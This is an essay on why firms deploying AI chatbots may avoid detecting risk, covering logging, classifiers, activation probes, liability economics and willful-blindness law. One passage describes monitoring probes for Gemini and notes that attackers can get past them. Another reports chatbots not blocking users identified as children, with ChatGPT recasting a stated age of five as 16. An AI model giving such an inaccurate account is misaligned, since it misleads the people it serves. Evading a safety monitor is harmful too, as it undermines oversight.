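# Strategic ignorance among firms that deploy AI: why a company may prefer not to detect risk, and which oversight rules change that

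## What it means for a firm to keep its AI system ignorant

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to obtain information that one could easily get, because having it would put one at a disadvantage. A landlord who must tell tenants about any known lead paint, but need not test for it, has a reason not to test. Firms that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems can face a similar choice. Using such a system produces a great deal of evidence about possible harm, and the firm decides how much of it to keep and examine.

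A company about to offer a chatbot to the public must decide whether to store the conversations, whether to run software that scores them for threats, whether to pay staff to read the high-scoring ones, and whether those staff may ever call the police or a relative. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its own arrangement in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated tools pick out worrying conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context and can ban the user. A small number go to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Another company could stop much earlier by deleting every conversation after a day, never running the scoring software, or leaving the scores unread.

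The company in this example is a deployer, a firm that puts an AI system to use with customers, staff or the public, whether or not it built the system. A developer is a firm that builds the system or substantially modifies it. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is, and a chatbot bill in the U.S. Congress expressly recognizes this overlap. Often, though, the developer and deployer are different firms. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that responsibility for a harm may be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customized the system and the user. Each may also hold a different part of the evidence.

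A risk signal is data from an AI system's use that indicates possible harm, such as a threat in a chat or a skewed pattern of loan decisions. A classifier is a model that scores content or behavior for a given risk. The firm picks a threshold, and any score above it counts as a flag. A firm can learn less by raising the threshold, without switching anything off.

### Logging, classifying, acting

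A firm can stop knowing at three stages: logging, classifying and acting.

A log is a stored record of what a system received, produced or did, and a firm without logs has nothing to search later. The best-known example involves staff messages rather than AI. Legal Dive reported that Google set employees' chats to delete after 24 hours and, under a policy called "communicate with care", told employees to copy a lawyer on certain emails so that the emails could become privileged (shielded from disclosure in court). Judge Amit Mehta, who found that Google had broken antitrust law, wrote of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He still declined to punish the company for the missing chats, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*, because he could decide the case without assuming that they were damaging. A chatbot company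 that deleted conversations within a day would lose evidence in the same way, though it would have a better privacy argument than Google had.

At the classifying stage, the firm keeps the records but never analyzes them for signs of risk. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives the example of Clio, a tool that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, uses to study patterns in conversations without exposing individual users. As of 2025, Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not business customers who reached the same models through its programming interface. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that trains a medical diagnosis system mostly on patients from one demographic group and never builds the tests that would show how well it works for other patients. The paper treats this as negligence, since nobody decided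 to avoid a result they expected. If an engineer had warned of probable errors and a manager had canceled the test to keep the answer out of the files, it would be strategic ignorance, though the two cases would look the same from outside the company.

At the acting stage, the system has raised a flag, but the firm does nothing about it. This is ignorance as well as inaction if no employee reads the flag, because the employees know no more than they did before. The legal scholar Anat Lior describes one such allegation in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026). A father's lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, who had formed an attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot, claims that Gavalas's account drew 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks and that Google never restricted it.

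In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) ran 1,050 scripted experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, using messages written as if by a child, a teenager or an adult. When the simulated child stated an age, birthday or school grade and then asked the chatbot to guess their age, it guessed below 13 in 93% to 99% of checks. The companies' policies bar children under 13, though Google admits them with a parent's consent. Yet in 720 experiments with simulated children, no chatbot blocked a user it had identified as a child. In one exchange, a user gave a birth date that made them five. ChatGPT answered "5", then called that a joke and put the user's age at 16.

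### Why AI changes an old problem

Firms have always been able to avoid looking for risk, but they could often truthfully say that looking was impossible. No company can have a supervisor listen to every customer phone call. But a chatbot's model already processes every word of every message in order to reply, so it has done much of the work of detecting risk before anyone asks it to.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how a firm can use this. As a language model processes a message it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text internally. A probe is a very small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. It flags a conversation when

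σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X stands for the activations, f for the small function that the researchers trained, b for a constant, and τ for the threshold. The function σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Since the activations exist anyway, the only added expense is the probe itself.

The Google DeepMind team trained its probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as full Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also combined the two by setting two thresholds. The probe classified the clear cases at either end, and only those in between went to a full model. With about 8% of cases going to the full model, the combined error rate was lower than either's alone, although the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already recommended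 using probes as a first filter. Google now runs probes in the public version of Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting cyberattacks, and a probe for threats of violence might do worse. Probes trained only on short prompts failed on long ones, and determined attackers could still get past them. A probe also needs access to the model's internals. A shop or hospital that rents a model from a developer usually lacks that access, so it must pay for a separate classifier or rely on the developer's.

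Reviewing the flags still takes a lot of staff time. If a service had 100 million harmless conversations a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, its staff would face 100,000 false alarms every day. AI has made it easy to flag possible problems, but not to judge which ones are real. Still, for a large company that builds and runs its own model, having no detection at all now looks much more like a choice than it once did.

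### Why a firm might prefer not to know

What it means for a firm to keep its AI system ignorant depends on what the law makes the firm pay for. A firm has actual knowledge of a specific fact if a court would find that it was aware of that fact. It has constructive knowledge if the law treats it as knowing something because it should have known. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, regardless of what it knew or how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

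Under strict liability, a firm owes damages whether or not it looked for the risk, and by not looking it loses the chance to prevent the harm. Ignorance benefits a firm most where liability depends on actual knowledge, as economists have shown in formal models. The benefit under negligence falls between the two, because a court may decide that failing to look was itself careless. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

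Lior (2026) writes in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, an article for a general audience, that if the law required AI companies to act on warning signs, some might monitor less to avoid learning of signs that would trigger this duty. Lior thinks courts would probably reject this as willful blindness, which means believing that a fact is likely true and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

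Records create a similar problem after something has gone wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, firms and their lawyers suppress the findings of incident investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and it predicts the same with AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot claim ignorance of a risk identified in its own system's logs. That seems right, and it gives firms that keep logs a strong reason to read them, but unfortunately it also gives other firms a reason not to start keeping them.

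### Innocent reasons for not looking

A firm may have good reasons to leave its data alone. The main ones are:

- *Cost.* Checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service, by Kramár and colleagues' estimate. Probes weaken this excuse for developers, but much less for a small deployer that rents its model, and they do nothing about the wages of reviewers.
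- *Users' privacy.* When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might report some users to the police, many people were furious, as Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism. Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn’t need to abandon the “actual knowledge” standard* makes the related point that if firms must answer for more than they actually know about users' ages, they will gather more data on users of every age.
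- *Signals too noisy to use.* Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police in August 2026 over apparent threats against its chief executive, and the man later said he had been joking. Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, tells the story and quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who warns that a low threshold would flag novelists working out a murder plot. Age can be just as hard to judge. When simulated children gave only indirect clues, such as a favorite cartoon, the chatbots that Figueira and colleagues tested guessed an age under 13 just 19% of the time after one clue and 42% after six.

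These reasons can be perfectly sincere and still suit the legal department. Deleting chats quickly protects users, and it also gets rid of evidence.

### Four tests

How could an outsider tell strategic ignorance from the innocent kind? Four questions help, though no single one is likely to settle a case.

A firm that skips an expensive analysis may just be saving money, but that excuse is weaker if it runs a cheap analysis everywhere except where the answer would create a legal duty. Figueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in chatbots. Given only indirect clues about a user's age, the chatbots were willing to estimate it in 61% to 73% of checks with apparent teenagers and adults, but in only 46% to 52% with apparent children. Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), actual knowledge that a user is under 13 brings legal duties. The researchers suspect willful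 ignorance by design, but their data don't establish it. The children's clues may have been weaker, and a company might train its chatbot not to guess children's ages for reasons unrelated to liability. A chatbot's answer also reveals little about what the company's own records contain.

*Does the firm analyze the same data for revenue?* If so, it can hardly claim that analysis is too expensive or too intrusive. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), the company assesses the content and context of conversations to keep ads away from attack planning, weapons, suicidal crises and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It also selects ads by the "context and intent" of the current conversation and uses age prediction to withhold them from minors, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers. Meta announced that from December 2025 it would use people's conversations with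 its chatbot to personalize ads, excluding some conversations but giving users no way to opt out (Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*). OpenAI also screens chats for safety, so its ad system does not prove strategic ignorance. A firm that analyzes chats for ads can still argue that detecting risk would produce too many false alarms, because wrongly withholding an ad does almost no harm, while wrongly sending the police to someone's home can do real damage.

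Written advice not to look is the most direct evidence of strategic ignorance. It is also the hardest to get, because communications between lawyer and client are normally privileged, and that may be why no such document has surfaced in a given case. One exception covers advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. A District of Columbia judge applied it to Meta's research on teenagers' mental health, finding that company lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work in order to reduce liability. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that Meta calls these routine and appropriate legal discussions. In July 2026 an appeals court refused to step in, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had sided with Meta. The court held only that the ruling contained no "clear and indisputable" error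 and did not say the ruling was correct.

If a firm changes its monitoring on the day a new law takes effect, liability was probably driving it, because users' privacy and the noisiness of a signal are the same as the day before. OpenAI's public statements offer a weak example, since they changed under public pressure rather than a new rule, and a change in wording may not reflect a change in practice. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police. A user whose account it had suspended without telling the police then carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which later led to lawsuits. By April 2026 OpenAI was writing "we notify law enforcement", and had made its criteria flexible enough to cover users who never spell out a target or a time. In December 2026 a group of 21 prosecutors complained that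 OpenAI still had no mandatory policy of alerting the police, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

California may provide a cleaner test of whether cost explains why firms don't detect risk. A 2025 state law requires chatbot operators to have protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts in users' messages. A follow-up bill, according to a California Assembly (2026) analysis, would apply the duties toward minors only when an operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor. Operators can use much the same technology to look for suicidal thoughts and for signs that a user is a minor. If they build good classifiers for suicide risk but none for age, cost will be a poor explanation for the difference.

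## Economic models of when not knowing pays

The private value of information about a danger is how much better off a firm can expect to be if it has the information. The social value also includes the expected benefit to the people whom the danger might hurt. A firm has a motive for strategic ignorance when the social value exceeds the cost of getting the information but the private value does not.

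Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot, and there is a 10% chance it has a fault that would do $20 million of harm. Testing for the fault costs $0.2 million. If the company finds the fault, it can spend $3 million on a fix that cuts the harm to $5 million. Without a test, the expected harm is 10% of $20 million, or $2.0 million. With a test, the expected cost to everyone together is $0.2 million plus 10% of $8 million (the fix and the remaining harm), or $1.0 million. Installing the fix without testing would be worse than either, at $3.5 million.

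Testing therefore saves society $1.0 million, or $1.2 million before subtracting the price of the test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, give a general formula for this saving. In simplified notation it is

A = C(unknown) − [(1 − q) × C(safe) + q × C(dangerous)]

where q is the probability that an activity is dangerous, and each C is the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. C(unknown) is the cost when the injurer does not know which kind of activity it has and takes the precautions that are best on average. The other two are the costs when it knows and takes the best precautions for that kind. For the chatbot, A is 2.0 − (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8), or $1.2 million. The saving depends on getting the information before choosing the precautions. How much of it goes to the company depends on the liability rule.

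### Strict liability and negligence

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard economic model. An injurer spends x on care, and the probability of an accident that does harm h is then p(x). The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so its expected cost equals society's, and it chooses the amount of care that is best for society. The same reasoning applies to information. If a court always traces the harm to the chatbot company, the company expects to pay $2.0 million without a test and $1.0 million with one, the same amounts as society. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) and *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell 1992) showed that strict liability leads injurers to learn as much as is best for society.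 Both articles assume that injurers are risk-neutral, which means they care only about average outcomes.

Under negligence, the result depends on what a court counts as fault. If the court judges the company by the actual danger, whether or not the company knew about it, an untested chatbot costs the company $2.0 million, because the court will blame it for not fixing the fault. Testing costs it $0.5 million, which includes the price of the test and a 10% chance of paying for the fix. Once the company has installed the fix, it has taken due care and owes nothing, so the victims bear the remaining $5 million of harm. The company saves $1.5 million by testing, although society saves only $1.0 million. It would therefore pay up to $1.7 million for a test that is worth $1.2 million to society. Kaplow and Shavell found the same kind of excess under negligence, where injurers buy too much advice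 about their liability. They also found that, under both rules, injurers buy too much advice about mistakes that courts are likely to make.

A more lenient court might ask only whether the company took sensible precautions given what it knew. If the company never tested and knew only of a 10% chance of a fault, it was sensible not to spend $3 million on a fix, so it owes nothing. It also avoids the $0.5 million cost of testing, so it is better off not knowing.

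One remedy is to treat failing to test as a fault in itself. The untested company then faces $2.0 million again and will test. If the test cost $1.5 million, more than it is worth to society, a well-informed court would excuse the company for skipping it, so the company would not waste money on it. This works only if the court knows whether the company tested and whether it should have. Shavell points out in a 2005 survey that a negligence standard cannot include a precaution that courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A company's decision to leave a file of chatbot scores unopened may be just as hard to observe.

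The company has the same reason to avoid testing if the law penalizes it only for dangers it knew about and left unfixed. Not testing costs it nothing, while testing costs $0.5 million if it fixes what it finds and $2.2 million if it cannot.

Companies often find more problems than they can fix. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) examines software security, where automated tools have made flaws much cheaper to find. According to Verizon figures that Sistany cites, organizations fully fixed 26% of a catalog of actively exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Sistany wants software makers to report what share of their known flaws they fix before releasing a product, but concedes that "any measure that rewards conversion penalises looking", because a company can improve its score by scanning less. Sistany's partial answer is to make companies publish the scope and settings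 of their scans alongside the score.

### How insurance can make ignorance attractive

Shavell and Kaplow left insurance out of their 1992 models. Bajtelsmit and Thistle put it in, and they assume that injurers are risk-averse, so that they prefer a certain bill to a gamble with the same average cost. They define the private value of information as

I = (1 − q) × U(safe) + q × U(dangerous) − U(unknown)

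where each U is the injurer's expected utility, a measure of how good its prospects are once its dislike of risk is taken into account. If I is negative, the injurer would refuse the information even for free.

An insurer that knew only of the 10% chance of a fault could cover the chatbot company against all harm for a premium of $2.0 million, leaving aside the insurer's own expenses and profit. The company's cost would then be fixed. If the company tests instead, it has a 90% chance of owing only the price of the test and a 10% chance of owing $8 million for the fix and the remaining harm, because no insurer will sell cheap cover against a fault that the company has already found. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this classification risk. Testing is $1.0 million cheaper on average, but a company that could not survive an $8 million bill might still prefer the premium. Staying ignorant offers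 this protection only with insurance, since an uninsured company that doesn't test has a 10% chance of owing the full $20 million.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle conclude that when insurance is available, information can have negative value to the party that acquires it, under both strict liability and negligence. This result probably matters more for a small deployer than for a large developer, whose shareholders can spread their risks across many investments.

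The effect also depends on what insurers can see. In earlier work on negligence, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information had a positive private value if insurers could not tell which customers had informed themselves, but could have a negative value if insurers could tell. An insurer that asks applicants whether they have tested their AI systems might therefore discourage some of them from testing. Insurers also do not always push for safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that insurers and policyholders trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers.

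### When looking raises the chance of being caught

Strict liability gave the right answer for the chatbot company only because the court could always trace the harm. In practice, many victims never learn what hurt them, and a company's own records may be the best evidence against it. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the law professor Jennifer Arlen works out the consequences for crimes by employees. Monitoring deters some employees, which reduces the firm's expected penalties. But it also makes the authorities more likely to discover the crimes that still happen, which increases those penalties. Arlen and Kraakman call this increase the "liability enhancement effect" in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997).

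Their example is a firm whose employees commit five offenses if it does not monitor them. The authorities detect each offense with a probability of 1/5, so with a fine of F per offense, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. If it monitors, its employees commit only three offenses, but the probability of detecting each one rises to 1/2. The firm then expects to pay 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. Not monitoring is therefore cheaper however large the fine is, and a larger fine widens the gap.

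A firm can also have too little reason to monitor even when monitoring reduces its expected fines. In another version of the example, monitoring cuts the number of offenses from five to two and raises the probability of detection to 1/3. Society avoids three offenses, but the firm's expected fines fall only from F to two-thirds of F. A fine of three times the harm would make the firm bear the full harm on average, but the fine would need to be nine times the harm to give the firm as much reason to monitor as society has. Arlen and Kraakman object that making firms pay more than the full harm on average would lead them to spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

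The chatbot company can have the same problem. Suppose a court traces the harm to the company 20% of the time if it has no test records and 80% of the time if it has them. Without a test, the company expects to pay 10% × 20% × $20 million, or $0.4 million. With a test, it expects to pay $0.2 million + 10% × ($3 million + 80% × $5 million), or $0.9 million. The fix cuts the harm to a quarter, but the records make the company four times as likely to pay for that harm, so its expected damages are $0.4 million either way. Testing and fixing would therefore add $0.5 million in expected costs without reducing expected damages. Doubling or tripling all damages would not make testing worthwhile, because the $0.5 million gap would stay the same.

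Arlen and Kraakman give several reasons why a firm cannot count on keeping its test results secret. Prosecutors who suspect wrongdoing can subpoena the firm's records, and US companies have no Fifth Amendment right to withhold them. Some laws pay employees who report misconduct. In one case Arlen and Kraakman describe, the government based its allegations against the trading firm Princeton Newport partly on the firm's own documents and recordings of its traders' calls.

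Withholding bad news can also reveal it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) takes up an observation by the economist Thomas Schelling that information can have negative value when other people react to it. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak, but an AI system on the defender's side does. If the defender is strong, the AI will disclose this to keep the attacker away. Its silence therefore reveals that the defender is weak, and on average the defender is worse off than with no AI. A company known to have tested its chatbot is in a similar position. If companies with good results publish them, customers and regulators may assume that a company that stays silent had bad results. A company that never tested can honestly say that it does not know.

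### Combining strict liability with a duty to look

Arlen and Kraakman divide a firm's possible responses to wrongdoing into preventive and policing measures. Preventive measures make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities detect it, as better security at a pharmaceutical warehouse does. Policing measures, such as recording brokers' phone calls, make detection and punishment more likely. For a chatbot company, training the model to refuse requests for help with violence is roughly a preventive measure, while keeping logs and scoring conversations are policing measures. The comparison is not exact, because employees and users may behave better if they think someone is watching, but monitoring alone does not remove a technical fault. More of the benefit of monitoring a chatbot therefore has to come from fixing the problems the company finds.

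Strict liability works well for preventive measures, because the firm usually knows best which ones are worth their cost and the court does not need to judge them. It works badly for policing measures, which can raise the firm's chance of punishment. Under a pure duty-based rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take the required steps. This avoids the problem because a firm that took those steps is not liable for what it finds.

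A duty can also make a firm's promises believable. Suppose that employees in the five-offense example believe the firm's announcement that it will monitor them, and only three of them offend. Under strict liability the firm would then rather not monitor, because it would expect to pay 0.6F in fines if it didn't, and 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring if it did. Employees can work this out, so they may not believe the announcement. A chatbot company that says it reviews dangerous conversations is similarly tempted to save money by skipping the reviews. If it were liable for not doing them, users would have more reason to believe it.

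But under a pure duty-based rule, careful firms don't pay for the harm that remains after testing and fixing. The chatbot company would pay $0.5 million for testing and fixing, while the total cost to society, including the remaining harm, is $1.0 million. If the chatbot were worth $0.7 million, the company would launch it and society would lose $0.3 million. The rule also depends on how well courts judge what a firm should have done. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a poorly defined duty to monitor is generally better than strict liability at getting firms to monitor. But too strict a duty can lead firms to report too much. Banks, for example, are often criticized for reporting far too many harmless transactions.

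Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a high penalty for a firm that neglects its duties to monitor, investigate or report, and a lower one, which they call residual liability, even for a firm that fulfils them. Residual liability equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the authorities detect 80% of cases, it is 1.25 times the harm, so the firm pays for the full harm on average.

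They also consider keeping strict liability but reducing the penalty just enough to offset the higher chance of detection that policing brings. They knew of no legal system that did this. They are more skeptical of promising that prosecutors will not use a firm's own findings against it, because few firms would believe the promise.

The table applies some of these penalties to the chatbot company, still assuming that courts trace 20% of the harm without test records and 80% with them.

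| Penalty | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Damages equal to the harm | $0.4m | $0.9m |
| 2.25 times the harm if the company did not test, 1 times if it did | $0.9m | $0.9m |
| 3 times the harm if the company did not test, 1.25 times if it did | $1.2m | $1.0m |
| Harm divided by the probability of tracing it (5 times without a test, 1.25 times with one) | $2.0m | $1.0m |

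A multiplier of 2.25 on companies that did not test makes this company indifferent between testing and not testing, and anything higher makes testing cheaper. The triple penalty with residual liability follows Arlen and Kraakman's mixed regime. Dividing the harm by the probability of tracing it restores the figures the company faced when courts could trace everything. But a court using that method must estimate how often it would have missed the harm, both with and without records, and cases that nobody noticed are hard to count.

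Large multipliers also fail against firms that cannot pay them. Five times $20 million is $100 million, but a company with less than $50 million to lose would still find it cheaper not to test, because bankruptcy would cap what it pays. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit as the two weaknesses of liability, and recommends combining liability with safety regulation. Inability to pay is common. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study of organizations convicted in US federal courts from 1984 to 1990, which found that about 36% had too little money to pay for the harm they had done.

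### Who checks the AI system

The firm that could check an AI system's output is often not the firm that built it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making the developer liable for harm with making the operator liable. The operator is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who asks an AI system whether to take a risky step that could harm someone else. When the AI hallucinates, its answer is right only by chance. The operator can pay to check the answer, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. If the step goes wrong, the operator loses some reputation, whoever is liable.

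A liable operator checks as much as is best for society, given how accurate the AI is. If the developer is liable, the operator may check too little. In one chart, De Chiara and colleagues consider a risky step that is worth 4 to the operator and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20 to someone else and 4 to the operator's reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these values, their formulas imply that a liable operator checks the AI's favorable answers when the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range, the operator avoids the risky step, and above it, the operator trusts the AI without checking. If the developer is liable, the operator never checks and always takes the step when the AI recommends it.

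Making the operator liable is not always best, because a developer without liability invests nothing in accuracy if operators cannot see how much it has invested. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can do better overall than developer liability only if it gets operators to check. Once AI systems are accurate enough that checking matters little, developer liability is better because it gives developers a reason to keep improving them. The best rule may therefore change as the technology advances.

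They also examine a rule that makes the operator liable unless it checked, in which case liability moves to the developer. This gives operators a reason to check, but it can produce too much checking. It can also produce checks that don't change what the operator does. If a court can see that the operator checked but not what it found, an operator with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination and take the risky step anyway, since the check has already shifted the liability. A rule that rewards firms for checking therefore needs some way to establish what they found.

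Another option is to share the liability. Colorado's 2026 law does this for discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, raising the operator's share of liability improves checking but weakens the developer's incentive to invest in accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same logic to longer chains of firms. If several parties could each reduce a harm, any party exempt from liability will tend to invest too little. For example, a human supervisor may be liable for approving the last step of a task, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

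*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models deployers that bear only a fraction of the harm their systems cause. They verify less than is best for society, and the fraction is especially small when enforcement is lax or the harm is slow to appear. By Arlen's argument, the fraction may also depend on whether the deployer verifies. The chatbot company bears 20% of the harm if it does not test and 80% of the remaining harm if it does.

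*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a better outlook for deployers in a model where one AI provider serves several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, while the provider may invest too little because it does not capture the full benefit. But the model assumes that accidents always bring the firms penalties or a damaged reputation, so we can infer little from it about a firm that can avoid those consequences by not looking for risks.

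### What the models leave out

The models only partly account for reputation. De Chiara and colleagues include it as a fixed loss, and Tsoy counts it among the costs of an accident. Arlen and Kraakman question whether the fear of losing customers after hurting people leads firms to look for danger, because the market works much like strict liability. Customers can punish a firm only for what they learn about, so the firm's own records can also increase its reputational loss. Reputation gives firms more reason to look if customers object to discovering that a company did not, but Arlen and Kraakman's model does not include that reaction.

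Employees who talk to journalists or regulators can weaken a company's incentive to stay ignorant by revealing the harm or managers' refusal to investigate it. In the chatbot example, not testing pays as long as courts trace less than 45% of untested harm, so leaks that raised the figure from 20% to 50% would make testing the better choice without any change in the law. But a company that expects employees to leak bad test results has one more reason not to run the test.

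Managers' interests may differ from the company's. Arlen and Kraakman mostly assume that firms maximize profits, but they acknowledge that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the burden of monitoring and do not directly pay the company's penalties. A manager may also have retired or changed jobs by the time anyone discovers the harm. Even under the rule that makes testing worth $1.0 million to the chatbot company, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs might consider only the $0.2 million bill and choose not to test, even though the shareholders would want the testing done.

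The chatbot example assumes that the test is always right. If the test wrongly flagged a safe chatbot as unsafe more than about 37% of the time, the wasted fixes would make testing a poor investment even under strict liability with perfect tracing. The example also leaves out harm to users who object to the company reading their conversations. Both omissions make testing seem better for society than it may be.

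## What the law counts as a company's knowledge

A company benefits most from ignorance where liability depends on knowledge, so what courts count as knowledge matters a great deal. US courts have two main ways of finding that a company knew something even though no single employee had confirmed it. They can treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge or add together what different employees knew.

### Willful blindness

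The Supreme Court set out the modern test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents, but did not tell him the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and gave Pentalpha a favorable opinion.

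SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge of the infringement, but that willful blindness satisfies this requirement. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha's chief executive was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for Pentalpha to hide from its lawyer that it had copied SEB's product, except to be able to plead ignorance later.

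A lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk, and the Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of it but did not. Neither has to think the fact is probably true or do anything to avoid finding out.

A firm that never forms a specific suspicion can fall outside this test. The company in the economic example thought there was a 10% chance that its chatbot had a fault. The Court did not put a number on "high probability", but 10% is hardly high. A company with millions of users may be sure that some of them are planning violence and still have no belief about any particular user. If it never installed a classifier, a plaintiff would also have to show that this was a deliberate step to avoid the truth, since indifference is not enough.

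The test therefore works best against a company that becomes suspicious and then stops looking. It is much weaker against one that decides, before it has anything to suspect, to keep no logs. Such a company may still be liable for negligence, and its directors have a separate duty to monitor, but a law that requires knowledge may not apply to it.

Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, thought the Court had already gone too far, because "willful blindness is not knowledge". He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and suggested that this might depend on a person's reasons for remaining blind. The majority's test makes no exception for good reasons, so a company that strongly suspected a user of planning an attack, and refused to open the chats out of sincere respect for privacy, would seem to meet both requirements.

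### Adding up what employees knew

The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) is the best-known decision on collective knowledge. Banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

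The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole requirement. The bank objected that this would let the jury convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge just as they divide up work.

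To convict, the jury had to find that the bank had acted willfully as well as knowingly. It could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. On indifference, the judge told jurors to consider whether the bank had tried to teach its staff the law and check that they followed it. This test comes closer to punishing a failure to look than anything in *Global-Tech*.

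The case supports adding up employees' partial knowledge less strongly than its reputation suggests, because the government also had evidence that individual employees knew all the relevant facts. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff speculated that he was a bookmaker. But the jury acquitted both head tellers of aiding the violations, so it may have relied on the bank's collective failings.

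Some later courts have not gone as far. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had knowingly made false claims. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* explains that some common-law courts apply a narrower rule, attributing to a company only the state of mind of the people who direct it.

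An AI company in a court that follows the First Circuit would take a risk by giving a user's threatening messages to one team and the user's account history to another, because the court could treat the company as knowing both. But the judge's instruction covered what employees knew, so it may not extend to what only a classifier has detected.

### If nobody read the score

Neither of these decisions involved software that evaluates information by itself. If a classifier scores a message as dangerous and the company stores the score, but no person ever reads it, there are good arguments both for and against saying the company knew about the danger.

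One argument that a company knows what its classifier flags is that it built or bought the classifier to notice dangerous messages. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* develops the work of some legal scholars who think a company's databases and algorithms are part of how it thinks, much as a notebook can be part of a forgetful person's memory. On this view, it matters little whether a fact is in an employee's head or on the company's server. A practical worry is that if the law counts only what people know, a company that replaces its human reviewers with software will be treated as knowing less even as it detects more.

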